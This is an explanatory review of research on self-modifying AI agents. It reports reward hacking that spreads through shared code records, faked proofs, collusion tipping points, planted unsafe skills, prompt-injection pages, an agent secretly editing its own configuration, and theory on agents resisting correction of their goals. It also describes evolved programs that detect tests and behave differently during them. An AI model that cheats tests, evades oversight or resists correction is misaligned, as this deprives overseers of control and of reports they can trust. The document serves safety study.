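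Groups of agents can have a tipping point. Han and colleagues had eight agents decide in each round whether to collude. If enough colluded, each colluder's capital grew by 20%. Otherwise, each colluder lost 20%. Agents that stayed out kept what they had. An agent that wants to maximise its expected capital should therefore collude if it thinks the chance of enough others joining is above one half.

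An early success raises that estimate and an early failure lowers it. When collusion needed only two or four agents, it spread over three rounds, even among agents trained not to collude. In one run that needed four, the number of colluders rose from five to seven to all eight. When collusion needed six or eight agents, the early attempts failed and collusion often died out almost completely. The same learning process weakened or reinforced the agents' training, depending on what they experienced first.

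The paper concludes that current training methods offer limited protection, but its third experiment is more encouraging. Agents in two opposing groups bargained over a number for six rounds, and the researchers counted how often an agent moved against its own side's interests. These violations became more common in the untrained model and in GPT-4.1-mini but stayed rare in a model trained to keep to its role.

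### When one agent's shortcut reaches the others

Agents' failures are also not independent when they share notes or code, because one bad update can reach all of them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer, so an honest agent had to fail the test or report it.

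Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Other agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' code, which was labelled as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In a direct comparison, 96% of agents copied a cheat labelled as accepted, but only 68% did so when one extra line said that an audit had reversed the decision. The first cheats also depended on what agents knew about acceptance. When 68 lone agents were told only that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and had no cheat to copy, 30 of them cheated.

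In Vaid's study, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. An update gate that rejects a harmful change but leaves it where other agents can read it may therefore protect less than its rejection rate suggests. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats would help.

For a self-modifying agent, it matters most whether the cheating lasts. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so the notes passed on little of the effect. Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours. The share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% within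 a few rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but their warnings kept it to 12%. No agent in these networks cheated on the next problem.

A cheat spreads more durably when agents store full instructions for it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of AI agents working on mathematical proofs that a computer would check. One agent found a way to make a conjecture trivially true by redefining its symbols. It saved the trick in its own memory for future runs, and the platform automatically added its accepted proofs to a shared library. Other agents found these fraudulent proofs when they searched the library for good techniques. The group soon appeared to have solved all 34 remaining problems.

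It is harder to tell how much agents corrupt one another outside experiments. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the Cooperative AI Foundation discusses a case in which agents shared exploits on a message board. Those agents were probably already looking for ways to cheat when they found the board, so reading it may not have been the main reason they cheated. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem because Vaid controls what each agent sees. They also show large differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time.

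### Weak starting points and newer models

Some of the 2025 results came from systems that were not very safe to begin with. The workflow agent refused only about a third of malicious requests before AFlow changed anything, and several of the Absolute Zero models started from base models, which have had little or no safety training. A decline in these systems is weak evidence about a carefully trained assistant. But SE-Agent started at 99.4%, and the models in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* started at 96–99%, so low baselines cannot explain the whole pattern.

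The age of the models is another concern. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests of harmful shortcuts and tools on 11 newer models. Several of the researchers had also worked on the original study, so this was not an independent replication. The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses from four of the newer models, without and with the misleading memories.

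| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 50 | 0 → 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 → 90 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 20 |
| Grok 4 | 40 → 70 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 70 | 10 → 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

Ten of the 11 models got worse, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was unaffected. However, experience made the same model less safe in the tests by Zhao and colleagues. Unsafe reuse of self-made tools averaged 43%, compared with 65.5% for the older models.

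Reminders to be careful had mixed effects. In sales, a reminder cut GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe responses from 100% to zero, but in customer service the rate stayed at 100%. Kimi K2's rate in sales rose from 80% to 100% with the reminder.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2026, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna, as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's realistic email, health and financial records. The agents first did ordinary tasks that encouraged them to be more efficient or thorough, and could update their instructions, memory procedures or skills. The researchers then froze each agent and compared it with a copy that had never changed itself. For every model and every kind of update, they found failures that they could trace to an earlier update and that the unchanged copy avoided. For example, a rule that was useful in one job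 could lead the agent to reveal unnecessary information in another.

The changed agents also completed more tasks in all but one comparison, so someone tracking only performance would have approved of the updates. However, the researchers repeatedly revised the tasks to find these failures, and they looked for tests that the unchanged copy passed. *SEABench* therefore shows that current models can fail in this way, but its failure rates don't apply to everyday use.

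Agents in use will also meet malicious users. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents alternating malicious and harmless tasks, erased everything except their saved skills, then gave them three more harmless tasks. They describe a user who asks for a script that sends private settings files to an outside address and has the agent save it as the team's standard. Much later, someone asks for the standard scripts, and the agent sets up the leak again. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the final tasks.

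The fix in this study worked much better than the reminders. A model checked each new skill and removed unsafe steps, and the system ranked skills by risk as well as usefulness when it retrieved them. In the agent tested, harm in the final tasks fell from 21.3% to 4.0%. The first version made the agent less useful in those tasks, but a gentler one changed its success rate by no more than 1.3 percentage points and still cut harm by 16.0 points.

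### When self-modification leaves safety intact

Liu and colleagues also ran an experiment in which self-modification did not reduce safety. Agents spent 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The agents used OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent's core instructions in a file the agent can edit. Agents running on more capable models tended to rewrite this file in response to what they read, although those with strict security instructions mostly left it alone.

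The researchers took the file that one MiniMax-M2.1 agent had rewritten and gave it to agents running on four different models. They then tested these agents on 30 web pages containing hidden instructions to hand over passwords or other private data.

| Model | Successful attacks with the original file | With the rewritten file |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
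| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16 of 30 | 10 of 30 |

None of the models became easier to attack. The first two differences are each only one test page, and all four results depend on one rewritten file, so the evidence for an improvement is weak. The test covered only resistance to hidden instructions, not refusals of harmful requests.

The posts the agents read probably mattered a great deal. Of the 100 most popular, 34 discussed safety and 12 discussed attacks, a mix the researchers consider unnatural. Agents that spent two days reading about security became, if anything, more wary. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues' agents became more cautious when their memories included refusals.

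Agents can also become safer by learning from their own safety failures. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) introduces a method for this called FATE, which reduced compliance with harmful requests in several families of models without making them refuse everything. Self-modification can therefore strengthen safe behaviour if the feedback rewards it. Most of the systems that became less safe were learning only to finish tasks.

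The 0.1% risk per update is still a guess, because none of these experiments measured how often an ordinary update causes harm. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, researchers would need to follow about 3,000 independent updates and find no harmful change. They would also have to recognise harmful changes, which can be hard because a change may look like an improvement, as when the customer-service agent's lesson about refunds came with a high rating.

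## Would an agent keep its goals when it changes itself?

None of the agents in those experiments recovered its lost caution on its own. According to an older argument, a capable enough agent would protect itself against drift, because a change of goals is a bad outcome by its current goals. If that is right, such an agent would correct some drift without help from developers.

### The argument for keeping a goal

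Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, made the case roughly in these steps:

1. An intelligent system takes the actions most likely to achieve its goals.
2. Changing its own software is one such action, and it affects everything the system does afterwards.
3. The system has to judge the change in advance, by the goals it has at the time.
4. A version with different goals would work towards those instead, and would usually achieve less of what the present version wants.
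5. The system therefore has a reason to refuse changes to its goals.

His example is an agent that loves books and might acquire the goal of burning them, which would be one of the worst changes possible according to its present goals.

The first step needs the most defence, since a system could have muddled or conflicting goals. Omohundro replies that such a system would waste effort. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever without ending up better off. A system that can improve itself therefore has a reason to remove such inconsistencies. In the limit, it would behave as if maximising a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. This is a reason a system might become more consistent, but it isn't evidence of how consistent any real system has become.

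Omohundro also allows three exceptions. An agent might have a goal that refers to its own utility function, save storage by deleting parts of the function it expects never to use, or deter attackers by adopting a desire for revenge, even if acting on it would leave the agent worse off.

### Three agents and one tempting edit

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized the argument mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that its conclusion depends on how the agent evaluates the future. They imagine a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug in its text interface. The bug lets the agent type a command instead of a move and replace its utility function with "return 1", which makes every outcome count as a complete success.

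Suppose the agent has ten games left and expects to win six. After the edit it would have no reason to play well, and would win none. Three kinds of agent would value the edit differently:

| Agent | Utility function it uses | Who it expects to play the remaining games | Value if it accepts | Value if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have later | Makes no difference here | 10 | 6 |
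| Ignorant | The one it has now | Its present self | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The one it has now | Its changed self | 0 | 6 |

The hedonistic agent accepts the edit. The ignorant agent has no preference, because it doesn't see that the edit will change how it plays, so it might accept by accident. Only the realistic agent refuses. Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts out choosing perfectly, every later version will also choose perfectly, as judged by the original utility function.

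The proof assumes that the agent never chooses wrongly and foresees how each edit will change its behaviour. It also covers only changes to the agent itself. A realistic agent could still tamper with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened.

A realistic agent protects whatever goals it has, including wrong ones. If its designers tried to fix a mistake in its utility function, the agent would resist. If they had built it to learn its goals gradually, it would have a reason to stop learning.

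### Why a proof of benefit is hard to get

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine must prove that a rewrite will increase its expected utility before making it, so it doesn't rely on the agent's judgement. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) quotes his conclusion that this rule also protects the utility function, since the machine would have to prove the new function useful by the standards of the old one. The chess agent could not prove that "return 1" wins more games, so it would have to keep its goal. The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with benchmark tests, which cover only the tasks it tries rather than every case, as a proof would.

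Proof also has a limit, which *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) calls the Löbian obstacle. "Tiling" means that an agent approves a successor much like itself, which approves another, and so on.

Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that the action is safe, and wants to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule. It can't work through all the successor's decisions in advance. It needs a general argument:

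1. The successor will act only if it can prove that the action is safe.
2. Whatever the successor can prove is true.
3. So the successor's actions will be safe.

If both agents use the same proof system, the second step requires that system to prove that whatever it proves is true. Löb's theorem rules this out for any consistent system that can handle ordinary arithmetic. Under the theorem, if such a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement. For example, a system that could prove "if it is provable that deleting the backups is safe, then deleting them is safe" could also prove that deleting them is safe, even if it isn't. If it could do the same for every statement, it could prove anything, and its proofs would be worthless.

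The obstacle blocks only blanket trust in a successor's future reasoning. An agent could still prove, for instance, that a faster sorting routine gives the same results as the old one.

An agent could get around this obstacle by giving its successor a weaker proof system, because a stronger system can often prove that a weaker one is reliable. But then each generation can prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical constructions that avoid the obstacle, though they considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved.

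Another way around the obstacle is to give up certainty. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would approve successors like themselves. But a little doubt about each change can add up over many, as a small risk of harm per update does.

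### When the agent's judgement is slightly off

Real agents also make mistakes in choosing. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied an agent that starts with the right goals but may choose slightly worse than the best option. Its plan at the start can fall short of the best plan by at most ε. Like many AI systems, it discounts the future, so each step's reward counts only γ times as much as the previous step's, where γ is below one. By step t, its self-modifications may have cost it as much as

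ε / γ^(t−1)

of the value still available, until there is nothing left to lose. The formula follows from the discounting. Seen from the start, a loss at step t shrinks by a factor of γ^(t−1), so a large loss far in the future can look like a tiny one.

For example, suppose each step's reward is between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, so the future is never worth more than 100 points. With ε = 0.1, the agent could lose 0.27 points at step 101, 15 points at step 501 and all 100 by about step 690. A single bad edit can cause this loss if it takes effect late enough, because the edit also replaces the version of the agent that might have reconsidered.

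By contrast, an agent that chooses perfectly but has slightly wrong goals or beliefs does not get worse over time, because it sees no benefit in changing them. The constant loss can still be large. If the agent's utility function is wrong by up to 0.1 at every step, it could lose 20 of the 100 points.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues stress that not every such agent would do so badly. They assume that the agent can change itself in any way at any time and that nobody can correct it. Human correction could therefore stop the growth if the agent still responds to it.

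That condition may fail even if the agent has no wish to resist. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) describes a "utility–learning tension", in which edits that raise an agent's score also damage its ability to learn. Suppose an agent sorts points on a line into two classes by fitting a curve, and is allowed to make the curve more flexible whenever that improves the fit. A polynomial of degree 19 can split any 20 points into two classes in every possible way, so a perfect score on 20 examples would be no evidence that the agent will classify the next one correctly.

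The capacity of a set of rules is the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way. Wang and colleagues proved that a self-modifying agent keeps a general guarantee of learning from limited data only if there is a ceiling on the capacity of all the rules it could ever reach. They propose an update gate with two conditions:

- The edit must reduce errors on separate data by a clear margin.
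- The new rules must stay within a set whose capacity the designers limited in advance.

An agent that wants a higher score has a reason to loosen this gate, so the gate needs protection too. Wang and colleagues don't claim to have solved that problem.

The guarantee assumes that all examples come independently from one unchanging source. The calendar agent breaks this assumption because its actions affect which problems it sees next. The guarantee also has to hold for every possible source of data, and modern neural networks often learn well without such a guarantee. So the theorem shows when the guarantee disappears, but not that a real agent would stop learning.

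*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the idea to safety. Human corrections are also a limited set of examples, so an agent that could no longer generalise from them would be hard to correct, whatever its goals. This is an inference from the theorem, and nobody has measured the effect in a working agent.

### Do today's agents have goals to protect?

Much of this theory assumes an agent with a utility function, but a language model has no explicit one. Its task usually comes from the system prompt, the standing instructions that the scaffold puts at the start of the model's input. When the calendar agent wrote its note about skipping tests, nothing made it compare the note with its goals. According to this objection, an agent without a stable goal has nothing to preserve, so the argument for goal preservation doesn't apply to it.

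Omohundro's argument assumes only that an agent behaves as if it had consistent goals, and experiments can check whether it does. *Technical Report* (Arike and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test in which an agent manages a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while messages urge it to cut emissions instead. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal, but models such as GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B kept to theirs almost perfectly for 30 steps.

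The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Many continued its drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the original goal. In a harder version, where the goal changed partway through a longer run, only GPT-5.1 did. The first handover used the record of a single GPT-4o-mini run, and results varied between repeats.

In another test, the researchers reversed the instructions. They had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its system prompt to put emissions first. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, while the version of Sonnet that reasons at length before acting usually switched.

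Qwen3-235B continued the behaviour in the record both when it held on to profit and when it adopted GPT-4o-mini's drift, so holding on to profit need not be a sign of goal preservation. Arike and colleagues had likewise found that drift came more from continuing a pattern than from the length of the input. None of these agents modified itself, but a self-evolving agent also reads a record of past behaviour whenever it consults its memory. If it follows that record over its instructions, an early mistake could become its goal in practice.

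Models seem to have some preferences of their own. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents broke some assigned constraints much more readily than others. The main factors included how well a constraint matched the model's values, outside pressure, and how much earlier work had built up in the agent's input.

### What happens when models edit their own instructions

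In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models write and repeatedly revise their own system prompts, starting from an empty prompt. Each model decided what to change, tested the new version in conversations with itself, and could stop when it saw no further improvement. Over 54 runs, the models kept writing down honesty, clarity and curiosity as values, even in one GPT-4o run with more than 100 revisions.

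This is some evidence of stable values, but it comes from what the prompts contained, not how the models behaved. The weights also stayed fixed, so the same trained model wrote every revision and could have put the same values back each time. Other parts of the prompts changed a great deal. For example, GPT-4o removed every mention of being an AI when told to make itself happier.

Stroganov also checked whether the revisions were improvements by each model's own standards. A model running on its old prompt compared answers written under the old and new prompts, without knowing which was which. A preference counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped.

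| Model | Comparisons | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The samples are small, and most of the Claude models' wins came from their first revision. Still, GPT-5.1 often kept changes that its earlier version rejected in a blind comparison. Although it was explicitly trying to improve itself, it fell short of the realistic agent because it wrongly predicted the effects of its changes.

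Agents might not protect goals that someone else assigns. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) gave coding agents running Claude Opus 5 short statements of values, such as a preference for bold changes or for caution. When the statements were fixed, agents told to be bold scored higher overall than those told to be cautious. When agents could revise the statements, the gaps between groups narrowed because the best performers got worse and the worst got better. The agents may have been moving back towards the model's usual habits, although more similar scores don't prove that their values became more similar.

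The theory therefore gives little reason to expect drift in today's agents to correct itself. Their stability comes largely from things they can't change, such as fixed weights or instructions that the scaffold restores before each session, as it did in Liang and colleagues' main experiments. An agent that could rewrite both would have to rely on its own judgement of each edit.

Better foresight could bring future agents closer to the realistic agent, which would reduce drift. But Menon and colleagues warn that agents may also be harder to correct if they hold firmly to their goals. An agent whose goals drifted before it learned to protect them would protect the drifted goals.

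## How far ahead can open-ended change be predicted?

A forecaster who can't count on an agent to keep its goals has to predict how it will change. This is hardest for an open-ended system, which keeps producing results that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) formally defines open-endedness in these terms.

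The results might be designs, programs or successive versions of an agent. An observer sees the first t of them and tries to predict a later one, number T. If ℓ(t, T) is the observer's expected error, the system is open-ended for that observer when it meets two conditions:

- Novelty: for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). For an observer who stops learning at t, something harder to predict always lies further ahead.
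- Learnability: if t < t′ < T, then ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T). Seeing more of the earlier results always helps.

The screen of static from the noisy-TV problem fails the novelty condition because the observer soon has nothing more to learn from it. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels stays novel but isn't learnable, because the past channels don't help the observer predict the next one. Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. A system that designs aircraft might be open-ended for an engineering student but incomprehensible to a mouse.

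An open-ended system must therefore keep surprising its observer, because the novelty condition applies at every t. An observer who studies the latest results and catches up is in the same position again. But the definition does not say that the surprises are harmful, or even large. Suppose the expected error is

ℓ(t, T) = 20% × (1 − 1/2^(T−t))

The expected error is 10% for the next result, 15% for the one after and 17.5% for the third, and it never reaches 20%. This system meets both conditions forever, yet an observer who keeps watching always predicts the next result with an expected error of 10%.

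Real systems may be open-ended only for a while. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AdA, an agent that learned from a pool of 25 billion possible simulated tasks. Its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training, because the tasks were not varied enough and its neural network was too small.

### Predicting a better player

When the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence, his editor's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

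Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* makes the same point with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict all of its moves could play as well as it did by making those moves. A weaker player therefore can't predict every move, but can still predict that Deep Blue will win.

*Vingean uncertainty* uses a chess example to show how forecasting an agent's next move relates to forecasting the outcome. If you assign a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and a program called RandomBlue picks its moves at random with those probabilities, your forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents. But you should expect to do far better against RandomBlue, because you know that Deep Blue is trying to win, and your list of probabilities doesn't include that.

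The argument fails in a game as simple as noughts and crosses, where a person can learn perfect play. A reader of the Arbital page also objected that someone could work through Deep Blue's calculations by hand. That would take impossibly long, but the objection limits the argument to predictions made without running the program. Developers can run a copy of an agent in a test environment, although the copy may encounter different events from the real agent.

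Predicting Deep Blue's victory also depends on knowing its goal. A more capable self-modifying agent is more likely to achieve its goals, but if those goals can drift, a forecaster can't infer from its ability what they will be.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Under Rice's theorem, no general procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour, as opposed to its code, has a given property. The only exceptions are properties that every program has or that no program has.

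No checker can determine, for every program, whether it ever deletes the backups. For any program P, one could write a second program that simulates P without touching real files, then deletes the backups if and only if P finishes. A perfect checker could therefore determine whether P finishes by checking the second program. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the general proof in this form.

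*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) concludes from the theorem that nobody can decide in general whether a machine will harm people, and adds that studying restricted classes of programs won't help. The theorem doesn't support the second claim. A program that only prints today's date provably never deletes the backups. Time limits help too, because running a program on a given input for a million steps settles whether it deletes the backups within those steps.

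A checker can also avoid the problem by making mistakes in only one direction. An update gate that required a proof of safety, much as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires a proof of benefit, would reject some safe updates but would not have to decide every case.

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that the general problem is undecidable. Instead of checking an arbitrary finished model, they propose building AI systems in a form that guarantees the wanted properties, including that the system always halts. A self-modifying agent would have to stay within that form, and an agent free to write and run any code could leave it. The designers would also need a definition of harm precise enough to use in a proof, which is much harder to write for harm in general than for a specific harm such as deleting backups.

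### When early luck lasts

The biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that if the history of life were rerun, evolution would take a radically different path. Richard Lenski's long-running experiment with twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* gives his argument some support. After 15 years, one population evolved the ability to feed on citrate, which had been available to all twelve from the start. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that after 30 years it was still the only one that could.

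*Evolution* argues that evolution is as predictable as any other science. It cites solutions that evolved more than once, such as the rotating motors that drive the tails of two very different groups of microbes.

*Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* found that chance and repetition can occur together. The paper uses "contingency" for cases where a mutation helps only after certain others have occurred. Such a mutation may be hard to predict at the start but quite likely once the earlier ones are present. A forecaster who keeps watching can therefore predict some changes better than at the start.

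Chance also affects an agent's history from the start, because its model usually picks each token (a word or part of one) partly at random. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that runs of the same agent typically diverge within the first few tokens. Each token affects the probabilities of all later ones. If the agent has memory, the difference can last after the job ends.

*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much results vary between runs by running two memory methods three times each on the same web-browsing tasks. The spread between runs was larger than for an agent without memory in 17 of 24 comparisons. On 180 tasks on the coding site GitLab, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 percentage points without memory and 7.8 points with a method called ReasoningBank. Three runs are too few to measure any single spread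 well, but the overall pattern is what one would expect if early differences build up.

The order of the tasks also mattered. In the usual order, which happened to run roughly from easy to hard, ReasoningBank scored 1.5 points higher than the agent without memory, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers shuffled the tasks, it scored 4.5 points lower. Some of its notes included advice to use a programming interface, although the agent could only use a browser. Giving the note-writing model better information about the tasks and the environment recovered 31% of the loss.

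These results show that early luck can affect where an agent ends up, but not that it usually decides the outcome. Some differences between runs may cancel out.

### Solutions nobody intended

Searching for a better score also produces surprises. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 accounts of surprising results from researchers who evolve programs or simulated creatures by copying, varying and selecting them.

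In one case, Karl Sims bred simulated creatures for their average ground speed over ten seconds. He hoped for legs or snake-like movement, but they evolved to be tall and rigid, and got their speed by falling over. In another, a program-repair system had to fix faulty sorting code. It made the code return an empty list, which passed because the test only checked whether any numbers were out of order.

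A third case is closer to the problem of testing a self-modifying agent. To stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, Charles Ofria tested every mutant in a separate environment and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to detect the test's fixed inputs and stop copying themselves during the test, while their copying continued to speed up in the normal environment. When Ofria made the test inputs look like the normal ones, the organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, so some passed the test by luck. He solved the problem by tracking how fast each line of descent copied itself in the normal environment.

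These cases show that optimisation can find loopholes that designers miss, even when nothing in the system intends to deceive. They can't show how often this happens, because Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising stories and chose the best from 90 submissions. The researchers were surprised by the solutions' methods but not by the direction of change, since every solution did well on the test that selected it.

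### Creativity and control

Closing each loophole as it appears may not be enough if the designers want results they can't specify in advance. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, compare the designer of an open-ended search to the regulator of an economy, who sets the incentives but doesn't design the products. The designer's goals, the search's reward criteria and the resulting agents' goals can all differ. For example, evolution selected for survival and reproduction, but people use birth control.

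More control could prevent some harm, but it could also prevent useful discoveries. Ecoffet and colleagues imagine one society where scientists study and share whatever they like, and another where a central agency decides what they study and share. Scientists in the first society might publish the design of a weapon, while those in the second would probably make much less progress. Real attempts to steer evolution have had mixed results. Breeders made foxes tame in 30 generations, but the cane toads that people released in Australia caused ecological havoc and didn't solve the problem they were meant to fix. The paper makes few confident recommendations and leaves open whether the tension between control and discovery can be resolved.

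Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* that open-ended systems are unpredictable, hard to steer, prone to drift from human values, difficult to trace, expensive to run and disruptive to society. They cite a report of an OpenClaw agent that set up a nightly job to add instructions to its own configuration file. People noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later.

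Their seventh risk is a trade-off between speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. Their example is OpenClaw, whose public collection of skills grew to more than 5,400 within 60 days of launch, while a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities. This shows that safety can fall behind during rapid growth, but not that it has to. Mao and colleagues' gentler check on new skills reduced harm while barely affecting the agent's other work, so some systems have room to become safer.

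Hughes and colleagues consider open-ended research essential for superhuman AI and want safety work to proceed alongside it. They point out that if people can no longer understand a system's results, the system is no longer learnable. It is then no longer open-ended for them, or of much use. Developers therefore have a good reason to keep the results understandable. But a system can keep running after it stops being open-ended in this sense, and people may fall behind because it produces results faster than they can study them.

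Sheth and colleagues also answer three other defences:

- Groups of agents may learn to cooperate without outside control. Sheth and colleagues reply that cooperation in a controlled test may not last under looser conditions.
- Open-ended search can find weaknesses in other AI systems. They agree, but say that the same methods can also produce failures that no test has covered.
- Safety rules may not work, or may destroy the benefits. They reply that they don't want broad limits on research, and that finding risks early could prevent harsher regulation later.

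Both sides want more safety research. They disagree mainly about how much of it must come before open-ended agents are used outside the laboratory, a smaller difference than their papers' titles suggest.

### What stays predictable

Average results can be fairly stable. *Evolve as a Team* (2026) repeated a whole self-evolution process from scratch three times. On one coding benchmark, the evolved teams of agents averaged 53.1%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, compared with 42.7% for a team that did not evolve. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) ran several self-improvement methods three times each, and their scores typically varied by one to three points. Variation of this size can easily hide a gain of 1.5 points, like ReasoningBank's, but not one of ten points.

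A stable average is much less useful for predicting a single run. In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (2026), an agent attempted the same task twice with the same instructions and random seed, a number meant to make random choices repeatable. One attempt won all six comparisons with a basic agent, while the other got stuck repeating a command and lost all six.

The test that selects changes gives the best clue to their direction. All seven models that Zhao and colleagues tested shifted towards acting instead of refusing. A forecaster can ask what else would score well on the test besides the intended behaviour. In the customer-service simulation, refunds earned high ratings, so a forecaster could have predicted the direction of the collapse but not its timing.

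Computing power limits how many changes an agent can make. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade. It estimates that effective computing power, which also counts better algorithms and spending on hardware, grows about tenfold a year. Scenario forecasts often extend such trends, but how much the extra power will improve performance is less certain. Scaling laws, which relate computing power to performance, have worked well only over a limited range.

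A modest uncertainty about the growth rate leads to a large uncertainty in the forecast within a few years. If effective computing power could grow either fivefold or twentyfold a year, the high forecast is four times the low one after one year, 64 times after three and 1,024 times after five.

Forecasts are therefore most useful when they cover a short horizon and start from new measurements of the agent. For a self-modifying agent, forecasters should count the horizon in updates rather than days, because an agent that writes 20 notes a day can change more in a week than another does in a year.

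### Restarting many copies from one saved version

Ecoffet and colleagues proposed a way to measure how much of an outcome depends on chance. Researchers would run a system for a while, save it, and restart many copies with different random choices. If the copies end up alike, the saved version and its later tasks largely determine the outcome. If they end up far apart, even perfect knowledge of the saved version would not allow a precise forecast.

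With copies from several saved versions, the researchers could divide the variation in the results, such as each copy's final refusal rate:

total variance = variance between the averages of the saved versions + average variance among copies of the same version

If the second part made up 80% of the total variation, no forecast based only on the saved version could explain more than 20% of it. The researchers would have to give every copy the same tasks in the same order, and test each final agent several times so that noise in the test didn't look like a difference between agents. Shuffling the tasks in a second experiment would show how much their order adds to the variation.

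The method can also show when an outcome became likely. Suppose 20 copies start from the version saved after 500 updates, and one becomes unsafe. If 18 of 20 become unsafe when they start from the version saved after 600 updates, something in those 100 updates probably made the difference. Restarting from versions in between would narrow down which updates mattered.

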